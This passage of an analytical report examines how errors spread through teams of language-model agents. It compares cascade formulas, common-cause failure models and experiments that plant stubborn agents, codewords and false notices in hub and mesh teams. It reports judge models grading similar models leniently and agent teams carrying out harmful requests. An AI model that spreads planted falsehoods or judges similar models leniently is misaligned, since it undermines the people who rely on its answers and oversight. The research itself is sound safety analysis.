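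*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that how strongly agents follow the majority depends on both the number of agents and the capability of the model. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, found lower adoption thresholds in five language models than in people who had done the same tasks, so human data are a poor substitute for measurements of the models. An analyst would need to measure F for the particular model, prompt, type of error and team size, and measure it again if any of them changed.

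### Recovery and correction

Agents can also recover, which the exact formulas rule out. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents turning harmful as an epidemic in which they can recover. It distinguishes self-correction, in which an agent returns to normal behaviour, from an outside reset or quarantine, which stops the harm but doesn't show that the agent can correct itself. It also treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment, because one-step benchmark results don't reveal it.

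Errors can shrink as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised the answers of those before it. They split every answer into factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how far it lacked support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also slipped, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported claims but lost some correct content. The chains used three different models, and the fall in the average score may partly reflect which model came last. Answers in these chains could also be partly wrong, which the formulas don't allow for.

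Unanimous peers are better at causing errors than at correcting them. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when their peers were divided and 62.9% of the time when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Models corrected a wrong answer 32.7% of the time when their peers were divided and 51.5% of the time when all six were right. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder and the peers gave no reasons for their answers. Still, the results suggest that a team can't rely on its majority to correct a mistaken agent.

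Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes makes it less likely to adopt its peers' wrong answers. Soffer and colleagues found that it halved conformity to a unanimous wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Qu and colleagues found that models also abandoned fewer correct answers when every peer was wrong, but not when the peers were divided. Asking models to reflect before finalising an answer mostly made them less likely to change it at all, which blocks useful corrections as well as harmful changes.

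Groups may stay wrong even when each agent is free to change its mind. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. On one question about gender policy, the ordinary agents adopted the stubborn agents' view and kept it after they were removed, although the ordinary agents had always settled on the opposite view when they started evenly split. On a question about energy, the group went back to favouring renewables even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed. In a study by Banerjee and Moghaddas, 30 agents also went on believing a claim after its permanent supporters had gone. "Never recovers" can therefore be a reasonable approximation for a group that already agrees. But these agents were judging opinions and forecasts that they had no way to check. An agent that can run a test or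 look up a figure might recover much more easily.

How soon an agent recovers matters as much as its chance of recovering. In the model by Niu and colleagues, an agent that corrects itself sooner sends less exposure over each link. With 30 links per agent, q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, R is 1.2. If agents spent a third less time spreading the claim, τ would fall to 0.08 and R to 0.8, so a new claim would tend to die out. The exact formulas can't represent this, because in them a failed node puts its load on its neighbours permanently. They are more accurate when a correction comes too late to matter, for example when the forecasting agent notices its misreading only after the procurement agent has ordered the extra materials.

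## Failures with a shared cause and failures passed between agents

The exact formulas also assume that each node draws its threshold independently, so an analyst who finds one weak agent learns nothing about the rest. This assumption probably fails for fifty copies of one model, because a question that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

### Common-cause failure in engineering

Aircraft and chemical plants carry spare sensors and valves so that one can fail safely, but a common-cause failure can disable all of them at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that the field has never agreed on a definition. Smith and Watson's detailed 1980 definition excludes cascades, because it requires each part to fail from the shared defect rather than from another part's failure. Under this definition, a faulty model update that makes 50 agents give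 wrong answers is a common-cause failure. The procurement agent's error is excluded because it came only from reading the forecasting agent's 105K figure.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to the same root cause. With the faulty update, the root cause is the fault, and the coupling factor is that all 50 agents use the same model. A company can address the root cause by testing updates more thoroughly, or the coupling factor by using different models.

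The most common way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a part's failure rate λ into an independent portion and a shared portion:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

Here β is the fraction of a part's failures that have a common cause, and the model assumes that a common cause brings down every part. Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, either of which can raise the alarm, and engineers test both at intervals of length τ. The average probability that neither works when needed is about

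[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

If λτ is 0.02 and β is 10%, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001. Failures with a shared cause therefore account for about 90% of the risk, though they are only 10% of each sensor's failures. Adding a third sensor and requiring two of the three to work changes the first term but not the second. A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives sensors a β between 1% and 10%.

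### Programs written separately

Programs can have common-cause failures even when their programmers work separately. One proposal for reliable software was to have several people write the same program independently and use the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

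Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Two programs from different universities failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

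Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones.

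The experiment used one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. If the difficulty of the task is a coupling factor, agents from different companies can still fail together when they do the same work.

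### Four nodes with shared thresholds

Correlation between thresholds changes the result of the earlier four-node example, in which F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x. If all four nodes have the same threshold, it is zero or below with probability 0.1, and every node then fails without any load from the others. Otherwise no node fails, because there is no initial failure to put load on the rest. These outcomes are the same on any network.

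On the complete graph, when all the nodes are equally strong, the mean fraction failed falls from 0.189 to 0.1, while the chance of total collapse rises from 7.3% to 10%. The mean falls because a cascade starts when a weak node fails and then brings down stronger ones, and equally strong nodes include no weaker node to start it.

The table adds two cases in between. In one, a beta factor of 10% applies to unprompted failures, so a tenth of them come from an event that brings down all four nodes. In the other, the nodes share one threshold half the time and draw separate ones otherwise. (All the figures are calculations.)

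| Chance that all four nodes fail | Complete graph | Star, exposure diversification | Star, damage diversification | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thresholds | 7.3% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Beta factor of 10% | 7.4% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Shared half the time | 8.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The shape of the network matters less the more often nodes share a threshold. The gap between the complete graph and the star with damage diversification is 5.7 percentage points when thresholds are independent, 2.8 when the nodes share a threshold half the time, and zero when they always do.

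Shared thresholds change the results most for the layouts that look safest. On the 50-node star with damage diversification, the chance of losing at least half the nodes was less than one in a billion with independent thresholds. If the nodes share a threshold 1% of the time, the chance rises to one in a thousand, so assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of at least a million.

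A shared threshold can also make collapse less likely. Suppose each of the four nodes still has a 10% chance of failing unprompted, but a single failure on the complete graph now brings down all the others. Total collapse happens 34% of the time with independent thresholds, because any node that fails unprompted brings down the rest, but 10% of the time with a shared threshold.

### How often language models err together

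To use these calculations for agents, an analyst needs to know how much the agents' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

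More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using CAPA, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, because good models often agree just by being right. The models in both studies are now old. The trend doesn't mean that joint errors become more common, since better models make fewer errors in total.

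Kim and colleagues showed that models' shared judgements can lead every firm to reject the same applicants, even when the models exchange no messages. In a simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the models, around 20% received none. Some of these people were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should have rejected.

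Comparing models two at a time isn't enough to find the chance that all of them fail. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. The table lists which models get each question wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | A and B | A and C | B and C | none |
| Second case | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models fails together on one question. But in the first case the three models never all fail on the same question, while in the second they all fail on a quarter of the questions.

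Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They all failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a "common-mode atom", a block of questions on which every model fails. This is close to the idea behind the beta factor. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A problem with a wrong answer in the key would also appear as one that every model failed.

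*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average model was wrong on about 32% of items, so roughly 16% of its errors were on items that all the others also got wrong. This isn't strictly a beta factor, because some of those errors would coincide anyway, but it is above the 1% to 10% that the engineering checklist gives for sensors.

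Kohli also converted the correlation into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. Ambiguous questions explain part of this, but on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

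### Whether different models, prompts and roles help

Using models from different companies lowers the correlation, but only slightly. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. In Kohli's test, the averages were about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

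Two of those three pairs were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the non-Chinese products in the AI Agent Index rely on these model families. Kohli's correlations for the three models average about 0.57, so by the same formula their three votes count as about 1.4 independent votes. The models aren't the latest and the task is narrow, but the result gives little reason to treat the three big providers as independent sources of judgement.

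A lower correlation may also do less good than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

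Across 15 open models, choosing the two from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the models' judgements it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers.)

The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers the joint error rate to 4.2%. A company that replaces a good second model with a worse one from another provider could therefore end up with more shared errors.

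Different prompts don't seem to help much either, though the evidence is indirect. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the models' output more random, the panel was worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered that to 1.94 votes. But Kohli made the same change for all nine models each time, so these results don't show what would happen if each agent had its own prompt. Kohli didn't test prompts that assign each model a persona, and none of these studies gave the models different tools.

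Giving agents different tools seems more promising, since an agent that can run a calculation can get information that the model lacks. The benefit would be smaller if all the tools read from the same faulty database.

A second provider also gives much less protection against a misleading question than against an outage, because models from both providers may get the question wrong in the same way.

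### The same error given to one agent or to all

Agents can also share a cause that has nothing to do with their models, such as a wrong document that they all read. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared a factual error in the agents' shared input with the same error given to only one agent. They built teams from three Qwen models, which worked together in six ways, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh. The teams answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles.

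The shared error lowered average accuracy across the six arrangements by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The error given to one agent lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh fell from 38% to 8% accuracy when all its agents received the error, while a team with a feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%.

This suggests that protecting the shared input would have helped these teams more than stopping errors from passing between agents. The comparison is somewhat biased against contagion, though, because the shared error reached more agents from the start and left fewer with clean information to correct it. The agents also exchanged messages in both conditions, so some of the 16 to 27 points may come from agents reinforcing each other's mistake. The 2 to 4 points are what remained after any corrections by the rest of the team.

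Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single agents could predict the response of the whole team. They ran each question with and without an error and had another model score how much the content of every message changed. They then fitted two equations for each agent:

input change = A × (changes in the source and in incoming messages)

output change = M × input change.

A describes how errors from different places combine in the agent's input, and M describes how much of the error the agent passes on. Both are tables of numbers because Yu and colleagues tracked four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevant content. Multiplying the tables along the message path gives a prediction for the final answer.

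The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured responses. The correlations were 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that went straight from the original error to the final answer. The improvement in predicting the size of the responses was much smaller, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method.

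These results are encouraging for the idea that a team's behaviour can be calculated from its parts and its layout, but they don't support the threshold formulas in particular. The equations are linear, so twice the error produces twice the response, whereas an agent with a threshold would ignore an error until it was large enough. Yu and colleagues also measured how far the answer moved rather than the chance that it was wrong. They fitted the equations separately for each arrangement, so the test doesn't show that measurements from a star would predict how the same agents would behave in a complete graph.

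### When shared causes and contagion combine

Layout can still matter when agents have a common cause of failure. The shared cause may only weaken the agents, as the faulty update did when it lowered their thresholds, and then how far the damage spreads depends on the links between them.

The four-node example can show the same effect. Suppose one week in four is bad, and every node has F(x) = 0.3 + 0.6x in a bad week and F(x) = 0.033 + 0.6x in a good week. Thresholds are independent within each week. Over many weeks, each node's F(x) still averages 0.1 + 0.6x, so measurements of single nodes would look the same as before.

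| Chance that all four nodes fail | Complete graph | Star, exposure diversification | Star, damage diversification | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week the same | 7.3% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Good and bad weeks | 11.4% | 10.3% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The gap between the complete graph and the star with damage diversification grows from 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, whereas it shrank when nodes shared a whole threshold. How correlation changes the importance of layout therefore depends on what the agents have in common. Layout hardly matters if they all give the same wrong answer to the same question, but it can matter more than formulas that assume independence predict if they all become a little less reliable at the same time.

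The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* describes the same combination in two banks that lend to each other and hold similar investments. A fall in the value of those investments weakens both banks. If one has to sell, the price falls further and hurts the other, which is then less able to survive if the first defaults on its debts. Together these effects can cause failures that none of them would cause alone. Banks with similar investments are also more likely to lend to each other, so the same banks tend to face both kinds of risk. The same may be true of teams of AI agents, since companies often build a whole team on one model.

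Shared errors also make each message link more dangerous. Suppose one agent checks another's work, each is wrong 10% of the time when working alone, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4. When the first agent is wrong, the checker has a 46% chance of also being wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Both figures exclude any influence the first agent's answer has on the checker.

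Goel and colleagues found that models grade answers from similar models more leniently. One Qwen model, acting as a judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% correct and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

### Separating the two with data

Logs may show that an agent read another agent's answer before making the same mistake. This doesn't prove that the message caused the mistake, because the agent might have made it anyway. The timing of the failures isn't decisive either, because failures with a shared cause can occur one after another, as in a cascade. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some common causes act gradually, such as heat or vibration that wears out several parts over time.

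An operator can learn more by running the same tasks with the message links on and off. Suppose each of two agents is wrong on 10% of tasks when they work separately, and both are wrong on 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%, so the other 3 points come from shared causes. If both are wrong on 7% of tasks once they exchange messages, the messages have added a net 3 points, since they can also correct mistakes. If the operator used a different set of tasks for each condition, each set would need about 460 tasks for the difference between 4% and 7% to reach two standard errors.

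A second comparison uses planted errors. Giving an error to one agent shows how far it spreads, and giving the same error to every agent with messages turned off shows how many accept it on their own. Yu and colleagues varied which agents received the error but kept messages on. Adding teams without messages would show how much of the 16 to 27 points came from the shared input alone.

For a system already in use, Yu and colleagues tried subtracting the part of each agent's decline that the agents before it could explain. When they disabled one agent, choosing the agent with the largest unexplained decline identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. The test involved only one fault at a time. Unexplained declines in several agents at once would point to a shared cause.

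Shared errors are hard to count in real work because operators often don't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody has to check the arithmetic to know this. The count is a minimum because the method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

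## Experiments with hub-centred and fully connected agent teams

In Yu, Lu and colleagues' tests, an error did far more damage when every agent received it than when only one did. But how far one agent's error spreads can still depend on the team's layout. Several groups have tested this by planting a fault in one agent and watching the rest of the team. Their results bear on the assumptions behind the threshold formulas, though they weren't testing the formulas themselves.

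### A codeword that reaches nearly everyone

*From Spark to Fire*, by Xie and colleagues, first tests how a meaningless error, a random codeword, spreads. The researchers gave the codeword to one agent in a team of five and let the agents exchange messages for five rounds. They ran the test 20 times for each network and counted an agent as reached once its output contained the exact codeword.

| Network of five agents | Share of agents reached | Fitted chance of passing the codeword over one link, per round |
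|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.000 | 0.67 |
| Complete graph | 0.982 | 0.37 |
| One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.92 |
| Chain with a few links back | 0.823 | 0.85 |

The star and the complete graph differ by only about two of the 100 agents in each test, which doesn't show which network is safer. The shares 0.982 and 0.823 can't be simple counts, because shares of 100 agents would be whole hundredths. An agent can also repeat a codeword without believing anything false.

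The paper doesn't say which agent received the codeword first, but in the star it was probably the hub. In a one-way chain of five, a codeword that starts with the third agent can reach at most three agents, and random starting points would give an average of at most 60%. The chain's result was 92%, so most trials must have started with the first agent. Xie and colleagues number that agent 0, and they give the same number to the hub of the star.

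The last column comes from a model of the spread. If s_i(t) is the chance that agent i holds the error at round t, then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j(t))],

where the product runs over all agents j that send messages to agent i. β is the chance that one sender passes the error on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The part in square brackets is the formula for independent contagion. When few agents hold the error, the model predicts growth if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. Here ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, as in Niu and colleagues' model. It is 2 for a star of five agents and 4 for a complete graph of five.

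This test for growth wrongly predicts that the codeword will die out in the one-way chain. The chain's largest eigenvalue is zero because no message can return to its sender, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the experiment.

The fitted β also can't move from one network to another. Suppose a fifth of the agents in a complete graph of five start with the error. With the values fitted to the complete graph, the model predicts that 68% will hold it after two rounds. With the values fitted to the star, it predicts 93%. (Both are calculations from the published values.)

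Agents in the complete graph read four messages a round and may give each less weight, which would explain the lower β. The fitting method could also be responsible, because it starts each calculation with the error spread evenly over all the agents, even though the outcome in a star depends heavily on whether the hub has the error.

Even two star networks can need different values of β. Xie and colleagues planted false claims in teams doing realistic tasks in LangGraph and CrewAI, two popular software frameworks that both arrange agents in a star. The fitted β was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI. The false claim reached the final output in 99.7% of LangGraph runs and 42.2% of CrewAI runs. The way the hub's software routes and reuses messages probably explains much of this gap.

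### Starting at the hub or at a leaf

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about where a project's data was stored. They counted an agent as reached if it used the notice or passed it on, but not if it rejected the notice. When the notice started with the hub of a star network, it reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When it started with a leaf, it reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

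These leaf rates are hard to interpret. Each team had four agents, so the agent that received the notice made up 25% of the team, and the rate couldn't fall below 25% if that agent were always counted. Perhaps the rates cover only the other agents. Or perhaps the chosen leaf often never used the notice, since LangGraph's hub decides which leaf works next and may never select that one.

The choice affects the average over a random starting point. In a five-agent star, the error starts at the hub one time in five and at a leaf otherwise. If the leaf rates from the four-agent teams also hold in five-agent teams, the averages are as follows.

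| What the leaf rate measures | LangGraph | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all five agents | 28% | 33% |
| Share of the other four agents | 42% | 46% |

All four averages are far below the 100% for an error that starts at the hub, and they may not match the result of any actual run. If the hub always passes on an error it accepts, LangGraph's 42% would mean that the whole team fails in 28% of runs and only the first agent fails in the other 72%. The exact star formula predicts this kind of split when the hub's failure does a lot of harm.

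Errors don't always start at a random agent. An ambiguous user request reaches the hub first, while a mistake on a web page reaches whichever agent reads it. An analyst would have to weight the two rates by how often each kind of error occurs.

### One stubborn agent among six

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an error that agents could check against their own knowledge. They built teams of six GPT-4o mini agents and told one agent in each team to defend a wrong answer and argue against anyone who disagreed. The agents first answered alone, then saw their neighbours' answers and reasons in nine further rounds. The researchers measured the average accuracy of the five agents that had not been told to defend a wrong answer.

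The stubborn agent sat at the front of the chain and at the centre of the network that the paper calls a star. That network seems to be a hub whose five leaves also form a ring, because the paper's figures for its average path length and the importance of its centre both match this layout and would be different in a true star.

Each cell below gives the final accuracy, in per cent, with zero, one and two stubborn agents.

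| Network of six agents | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.7, 84.2, 81.4 | 65.8, 65.4, 63.6 | 87.6, 83.7, 82.7 |
| Complete graph | 93.5, 80.4, 58.5 | 63.8, 58.3, 40.9 | 89.4, 85.8, 73.5 |
| Hub with a ring | 92.9, 66.8, 57.0 | 66.7, 53.5, 39.0 | 89.4, 84.8, 73.2 |

The paper concludes that more connected teams are more vulnerable. But with one stubborn agent, the complete graph does better than the hub with a ring on all three sets of questions, even though it has more links.

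Exposure diversification explains the results better. In the complete graph, one of each agent's five neighbours is stubborn, a load of 0.2. In the hub with a ring, one of three neighbours is stubborn, a load of 0.33. In the chain, only the second agent hears the stubborn agent directly, so the average load at the start is 0.1. This order matches the accuracy on facts and commonsense questions but not on maths, where the three networks have similar accuracy.

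The complete graph also provides some evidence for thresholds. After the first exchange of answers about facts, agents were wrong 6.2% of the time with no stubborn agent, 10.3% with one and 20.3% with two. Under independent contagion, the second stubborn agent should add less error than the first, bringing the rate to about 14.3%. The other two sets of questions show the same pattern, which fits a response function that gets steeper as load rises, at least for this model and at low loads.

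Those three percentages can serve as estimates of F(0), F(0.2) and F(0.4), which makes a rough test of the exact formula possible. Treat the stubborn agent as failed from the start and give the other five thresholds drawn from F. F is unknown above 0.4, but it must lie between 20.3% and 1. The formula then predicts that between 14% and 25% of answers will be wrong at the end. The actual figure was 19.6%. For maths the prediction is 12% to 21%, and the actual figure was 14.2%. (The predictions are calculations, not results from the paper.)

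The test is weak because the ranges are wide. The timing also fits fixed thresholds poorly, since they would limit a cascade among five agents to at most five rounds, but accuracy on facts was still falling in the ninth. Agents that reconsider their answer every round, and sometimes give in late, would produce this pattern.

The choice of model affected accuracy more than the layout did. With Claude 3 Haiku in place of GPT-4o mini, final accuracy on facts was 28.6% in the chain, 18.9% in the complete graph and 9.4% in the hub with a ring. The layouts ranked in the same order, but each figure was more than 55 percentage points lower. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better or worse at resisting an agent that persists in a false claim.

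*NetSafe* also includes a six-agent network with two hubs, which kept 81.2% accuracy on facts, compared with 66.8% with one hub. If the stubborn agent was again at a hub, the second hub prevented more than half of the damage.

### Teams whose judge still works

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that a hub can also limit the spread of errors. They tested six existing team designs, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging which of two chatbots gave the better answer. In each team, they made one worker faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting mistakes into its messages. They counted it as a failure if the whole team's final result got worse.

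Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two ways of adding mistakes, which doesn't fit an average of 5.5%, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.)

One of the hierarchical teams had two debaters and a judge, and the other had four agents, including a critic that gave the final answer. The judge and the critic were never the faulty agents, so both teams were close to a star network whose hub is not faulty. Huang and colleagues credit the result to a higher-level agent seeing several versions of the answer.

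The flat teams are a poor test of the complete graph. One had only two agents, and a two-agent star is the same network as a two-agent complete graph. One flat team and one chain were tested only on programming, the task where performance fell most, so the gap between hierarchical teams and the rest may look larger than it is.

Huang and colleagues also tested faults in the agents that assign work. In a five-agent chain, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In a two-agent team, it was 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the other agent was. Faults in the agents that assign work did more harm, but the differences are small compared with the gap between hub and leaf starts in the LangGraph and CrewAI teams.

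Some planted mistakes improved the team's work. In one run, an agent noticed an inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. The debating team's scores for judging chatbots rose by as much as 12.1%. A threshold model can't produce this result, because a failed neighbour in the model can only add load.

Checking agents' work could undo most of the damage from a faulty agent without changing the team's layout. A three-agent chain scored 76.2 on programming when all its agents worked properly and 43.3 with a faulty one. The score recovered to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that corrected every message.

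### Why the rankings disagree

| Experiment | Agents | Where the error started | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Spark to Fire*, codeword | 5 | Probably the hub, or the first agent in a chain | Repeating the codeword | Reached 100% in the star, 98% in the complete graph, 92% in the chain |
| *From Spark to Fire*, outdated notice | 4 | Hub or leaf of a star | Using or passing on the notice | 100% from the hub, 10% to 16% from a leaf |
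| *NetSafe*, facts | 6 | Centre, or the first agent in a chain | A wrong answer from an ordinary agent | Accuracy of 84% in the chain, 80% in the complete graph, 67% in the hub with a ring |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 5 | A worker | A worse final result | Fell 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams, 23.7% in chains |

Hub-centred teams came last in *NetSafe*, mainly because the hub was the source of the error, and first in Huang and colleagues' experiment, mainly because the hub judged other agents' work well. The results of the threshold formulas depend just as much on the hub's reliability.

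The chain's results conflict for a different reason. *NetSafe* averages its results over all the ordinary agents, and those far from the stubborn agent rarely received its argument. Huang and colleagues scored only the final product, and in a chain a faulty programmer's code goes into that product with no second version to compare it with. So a chain can protect most of its agents and still produce bad work. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, where every agent revised the whole answer, unsupported claims became less common along the chain.

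Where the failure started mattered a lot in the LangGraph and CrewAI stars but hardly at all in *NetSafe*. In *NetSafe*, accuracy on commonsense questions ended at 53.5% with the stubborn agent at the centre and 55.5% with it on the ring. An agent on the ring could argue directly with two other ring agents as well as the hub, and it kept arguing in every round, whereas a LangGraph leaf speaks only when the hub calls on it.

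More rounds can widen the accuracy gap between layouts. After the first exchange about facts in *NetSafe*, accuracy was 89.7% in the complete graph and 88.8% in the hub with a ring. After nine exchanges, the gap was 14 points. A single-round test would have shown almost no effect of layout. Errors also become harder to remove as exchanges continue. In one workflow in *From Spark to Fire*, a correction at the second step had to undo an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step.

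The number of messages alone doesn't explain the rankings. If every link carries messages both ways, a complete graph of six agents sends 30 messages a round and a hub with a ring sends 20, but the complete graph was more accurate. Extra messages can carry corrections as well as errors. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that moderately sparse networks usually performed best because they held back errors while still letting useful information through. Niu and colleagues' model gives a similar result when exposure to an error per link is fixed.

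The content of the messages may matter more than the layout. The outdated notice, which agents had no way to check, reached whole teams, but most GPT-4o mini agents kept the right answer when the stubborn agent made factual claims they could check. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a filter that screened the claims in each message had a much larger effect than the layout. Without the filter, planted claims reached 80% of agents in a star and 76% in a complete graph. With the filter at its lightest setting, they reached 18% and 17%.

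The ranking can also depend on the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compares how often teams carry out harmful requests, not how errors spread. On one set of tasks, the rate was 9.1% for stars, 13.6% for complete graphs and 15.9% for chains, against 4.5% for a single agent. On another set, the complete graph had a lower rate than every other team and the single agent.

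Layout may also affect the kind of failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, examined 851 recorded runs in which other researchers had labelled the failures. Chains tended to lose information between agents, teams with a central agent tended to fail when checking the result, and teams that shared a pool of messages tended to drift away from their instructions. Different layouts often came from different software, which could explain part of the pattern, but it was similar in 408 runs in which all the layouts used the same code. Given these differences, a response function F that covers only missing information would make chains look worse, and stars better, than one that covers every kind of failure. The labels don't show how many agents failed.

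An analyst would also need to measure F inside a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks. If being in a team itself makes agents fail more often, testing them alone would underestimate F(0).

### Averages without a distribution

Xie and colleagues, *NetSafe* and Huang and colleagues all report averages rather than the full distribution that the exact formulas predict. *From Spark to Fire* comes closest, with some standard deviations and a chart showing the range of the middle half of the runs.

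A standard deviation can at least show that results varied around the average. In a chain of four agents built with LangChain, another framework, the outdated notice reached 89.2% of agents on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. Different mixtures of outcomes would fit these figures, including one in which the notice reached all four agents in 80% of runs, two agents in 16% and only the first agent in 4%.

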